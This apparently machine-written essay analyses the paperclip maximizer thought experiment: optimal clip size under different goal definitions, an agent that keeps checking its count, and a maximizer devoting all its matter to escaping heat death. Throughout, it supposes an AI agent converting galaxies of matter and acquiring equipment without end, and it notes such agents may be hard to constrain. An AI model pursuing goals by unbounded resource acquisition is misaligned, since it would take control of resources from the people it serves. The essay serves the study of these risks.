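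A paperclip maximizer can't convert everything into paperclips, since it needs a machine to bend the last piece of wire. But it could build its machines partly out of paperclips, linked together as frames or chains. If clips in use count toward the goal, those parts would count from the start and wouldn't need to be converted.

This comparison assumes the maximizer knows T0 and T1. The maximizer may never convert a sleeping computer that it keeps in case of unforeseen dangers. The other goals lead to different outcomes.

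| What the agent counts | Best size for a clip | When to convert the last machines |
|---|---|---|
| Clips ever made | The smallest allowed | When they have just enough fuel left for the job |
| Clips at a set date | The smallest that will survive until then | Just before the count |
| Clip-seconds | The smallest, unless rounding along the surface ends its life | When more clips are worth more than longer-lasting ones |
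| Ten clips kept in existence | The toughest allowed, since metal is plentiful | Never, because an eleventh clip is useful only as a spare |

(This table and the conversion rule are inferences from the definitions.)

### An agent that keeps checking

Besides countering decay, an agent might keep a mind running to check that it has met its goal. According to *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom argues that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips would never have a good reason to stop. Even after it seems to have made them, it might have miscounted, or its memory might be false. Becoming slightly more certain is always worth more to it than doing nothing, so it would keep checking and build more and more equipment to check with.

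Each further check for errors is worth much less than the last. If a check catches an error nine times in ten, the chance of an undetected error after n checks that find nothing is roughly 10^-n. An agent that wants as many clips as possible will eventually stop checking, because it could use the matter to make more clips. The iron from a galaxy of 100 billion suns would make 2 × 10^44 clips. If a hidden error could make the agent lose all of them, and each check uses up one clip's worth of metal, it should stop after about 45 checks. An agent that wants only ten clips gives up nothing by continuing, so the more modest goal leads to more checking.

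Even the ten-clip agent has reasons to stop checking. Handling a clip might damage it, and once that risk exceeds the remaining doubt, another inspection does more harm than good. A check is also useless if the agent could do nothing about a bad result, for example because it has no fuel left to make a replacement.

As with backup copies, a shared fault limits what repetition can do, and faulty perception could spoil every recount. Ordinary recounting is automatic, but finding a new kind of check that doesn't share the old fault takes open-ended thought. An agent that must keep ten clips in existence, and can never rule out every mistake, therefore has a better reason to go on thinking than the standard paperclip maximizer does. With constant dark energy its fuel is finite, though, and so is its checking. (The numbers and these limits are inferences from Bostrom's argument.)

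*Superintelligence 12* mentions several features that might keep an agent from building so much equipment, including risk aversion, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. A commenter proposes capping the agent's computing, energy and working area, and setting a level of certainty, such as 89 to 95%, that counts as good enough. In the example above, two checks would be enough to pass 95%. According to the discussion, Bostrom considers similar limits and still expects such an agent to be extremely difficult to constrain.

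### Searching for a way out of heat death

A time-weighted maximizer has no upper limit on what it could gain. If some undiscovered physics allowed it to keep making clips forever, its gain would be infinite, so even a tiny chance of that would outweigh every clip the ordinary universe could hold.

The argument also works with a very large finite prize. Suppose that devoting all its matter to research would give the maximizer a 10^-20 chance of finding a way out, and that success would yield 10^30 times the ordinary total. If the chance is proportional to the matter used, each percent of its matter devoted to research loses 1% of the ordinary total and gains an expected 10^8 times that total. The maximizer should therefore devote everything to research and make no clips until it succeeds. The conversion that creates the upkeep problem might then never happen.

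The known ideas for escape are highly speculative, and some would not help a maximizer even if they worked:

- Smolin has proposed that new universes form inside black holes. Nobody knows how to send a clip or a set of instructions into one. LessWrong's definition also counts clips "over the lifetime of the universe", so clips in another universe might not count.
- Tipler argued that a collapsing universe could supply energy for infinitely many computations before the end. That might suit a mind, but the heat would melt the paperclips.
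- A civilization might try to change dark energy. Sandberg and colleagues think this unlikely to be possible, and any change would probably spread no faster than light. Dark energy makes up 68.3% of the universe's energy, so even a slight change could release an enormous amount of ordinary energy and be as destructive as vacuum decay.

Research might also end early. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a million years of technological development is enough to master the basic laws of nature, and they describe advanced civilizations as having mainly "seen it all". But an agent that takes infinite prizes seriously would keep looking for an escape until it was completely certain that none exists, and no evidence could make it that certain.

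Infinite payoffs also undermine the argument for research. If research has some chance of leading to endless clips, then making clips or waiting also has some chance of leading to them by luck. Every option then has infinite expected value, so the agent can't use expected value to rank them. It would need an extra rule, such as preferring the option with the best chance of an endless supply.

A goal whose value levels off avoids the problem. Suppose the agent's satisfaction with a total of U clip-seconds is

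1 − e^(−U/U*)

where U* is the total it expects from the ordinary universe. The most it can gain from an infinite supply is now limited, and a chance p of getting one is worth giving up a share p of its matter. If p is 10^-20, a maximizer with a galaxy's worth of iron should spend about 2 × 10^21 kilograms on the search, roughly twice the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. (The formula is one simple choice among many, and nobody has a sound estimate of p.) It would do best to spend most of this early, while it still has enough energy for large experiments.
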